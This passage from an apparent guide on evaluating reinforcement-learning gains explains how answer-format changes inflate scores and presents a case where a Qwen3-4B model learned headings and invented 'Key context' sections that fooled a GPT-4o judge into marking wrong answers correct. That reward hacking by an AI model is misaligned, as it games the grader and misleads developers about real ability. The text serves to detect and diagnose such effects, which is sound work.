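The last column is the strict gain minus the lenient gain, divided by the strict gain. In the first row, the model could already produce most of the answers and learned to put them inside the tags. In the second, it had rarely stated a right answer outside the tags, perhaps because it often ran out of tokens. In that case, learning to finish its answers would be a real improvement, even though accuracy among readable answers barely changed.

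Zongye Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, applied this method to released models. Training on mathematics appeared to raise scores on general multiple-choice tests by an average of 22.5 points across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models when answers were read with extractors from public code. When Lyu read the same outputs with one extractor that accepted boxed and unboxed answers, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain came from answer format. The share was about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, so developers have to measure it for their own model.

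A simplified extractor for multiple-choice answers could look like this:

```python
PLACES = [
    ANSWER_OPEN + r"\s*([A-D])\s*" + ANSWER_CLOSE,
    r"\\boxed\{\(?([A-D])\)?\}",
    r"(?i:answer is:?|answer:)\s*\(?([A-D])\b",
    r"(?m)^\(?([A-D])[.)]?$",
]

def stated_answer(text):
    for place in PLACES:
        found = re.findall(place, text)
        if found:
            return found[-1]
    return None
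```

If it finds nothing, the answer counts as wrong. Dropping the question instead could inflate the score, because the dropped questions may be the hard ones.

An extractor can also be too lenient. One version that guessed from loose cues found answers in 80.4% of an original model's outputs and 99.8% of the trained model's. The format share was 55% with this version, compared with 88% with a more careful extractor. Even the careful version missed many answers from one original model, which had written out the whole option on a separate line. The developer should therefore report how often the extractor finds an answer for each model, and read some of the outputs where it finds none.

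Rescoring shows how much of the gain comes from format, but not which reward caused it. To find that out, the developer needs a second run with the same model, data and settings but without the auxiliary term. The correctness check in that run has to accept untagged answers, or it will still reward the tags indirectly.

*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) compares gains under strict scoring, which requires a marker before the answer, and lenient scoring, which does not. Training raised a Qwen model's score by 62.68 points under strict scoring but by 7.33 under lenient scoring. SmolLM2 gained 31.15 points under strict scoring and lost 0.78 under lenient scoring. Longer training increased the gains under lenient scoring too, so the share of the gain due to format in a short run may not apply to a long one.

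The runs with and without the tag reward each need both kinds of scoring. In the invented example, if the run without the tag reward also reaches a lenient score of 75%, the tag reward made answers readable without making them better. If that run reaches only 60%, the tag reward probably helped the model learn. Confirming a small difference takes repeated runs and a large test set, because the standard error of a 75% score on 500 questions is about two percentage points.

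### A judge misled by headings

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, April 2026) describes a run in which the score rose because of formatting that nobody had meant to reward. It was one of 16 runs that combined four models with four mixtures of training data and rewards. This one used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference, using a long grading prompt with many examples and special rules. A verdict of "correct" earned 1 point, and anything else earned 0.

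The same judge also graded answers to questions from SimpleQA, which weren't in the training data. The model scored around 5% on them for about 400 steps. Its score then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred steps, while its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

Su checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. The table gives end-of-training results for 150 SimpleQA questions.

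| Qwen3-4B | Judged correct | Contains the reference | Judged correct but lacks the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% | 12% of those judged correct |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% | 85% of those judged correct |
| Trained on a mixture | 4.7% | 10.0% | 29% of those judged correct |

The post's summary says that only 6.7% of the "correct" answers contained the reference, but its table gives 6.7% as the share of all answers. The judge accepted about 47 of the 150 answers (31.3%), and about 40 of those lacked the reference. The post doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak of 95%. Word matching can miss a correct paraphrase, but that can't easily explain why the gap appeared in only one run.

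Next, Su ran the judge five times on the same answers. The SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34%, so random variation in the judge wasn't the cause. The outputs did look unusual. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section.

In a test of whether this style affected the verdicts, GPT-4o was told to add headings and bullet points to several models' answers without changing their content. The judge then regraded them. The untrained model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA and by 7.3 points on HotpotQA. The other models that hadn't learned the style gained 11 to 13 points. The HotpotQA-only model lost 4 points on HotpotQA, which fits the idea that it had already found a style that earned higher scores from the judge. It gained 10 points on SimpleQA, which fits less well, although it lost 1.3 points when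 a different model did the reformatting.

This is good evidence that formatting influenced the judge, but GPT-4o may have corrected some answers while rewriting them. Checking again whether the rewritten answers contained the reference would have tested this, as would adding the headings with a simple program.

Su then switched to a five-line prompt, asking the judge only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. The problem didn't return in many later runs. The simpler prompt may be the reason, but the temperature, which controls how random the judge's output is, also dropped from 0.5 to 0, and the judge's output limit dropped from 10 tokens to 4. The fault had appeared in only one of 16 earlier runs. If each new run had the same one-in-16 chance, 16 runs would all avoid it about 36% of the time even with the old judge. Grading the saved answers with the new prompt would be a quicker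 and more direct test.

The diagnosis required saved outputs, reference answers, other runs for comparison and a judge that could grade the same text again. Holding the SimpleQA questions out of training didn't prevent the false gain, because the same judge graded the answers and supplied the training reward. The sudden jump made this case easy to notice. A slower rise could have looked like learning, so a developer who uses a judge should run the reference check at every evaluation, even when the curve looks normal.
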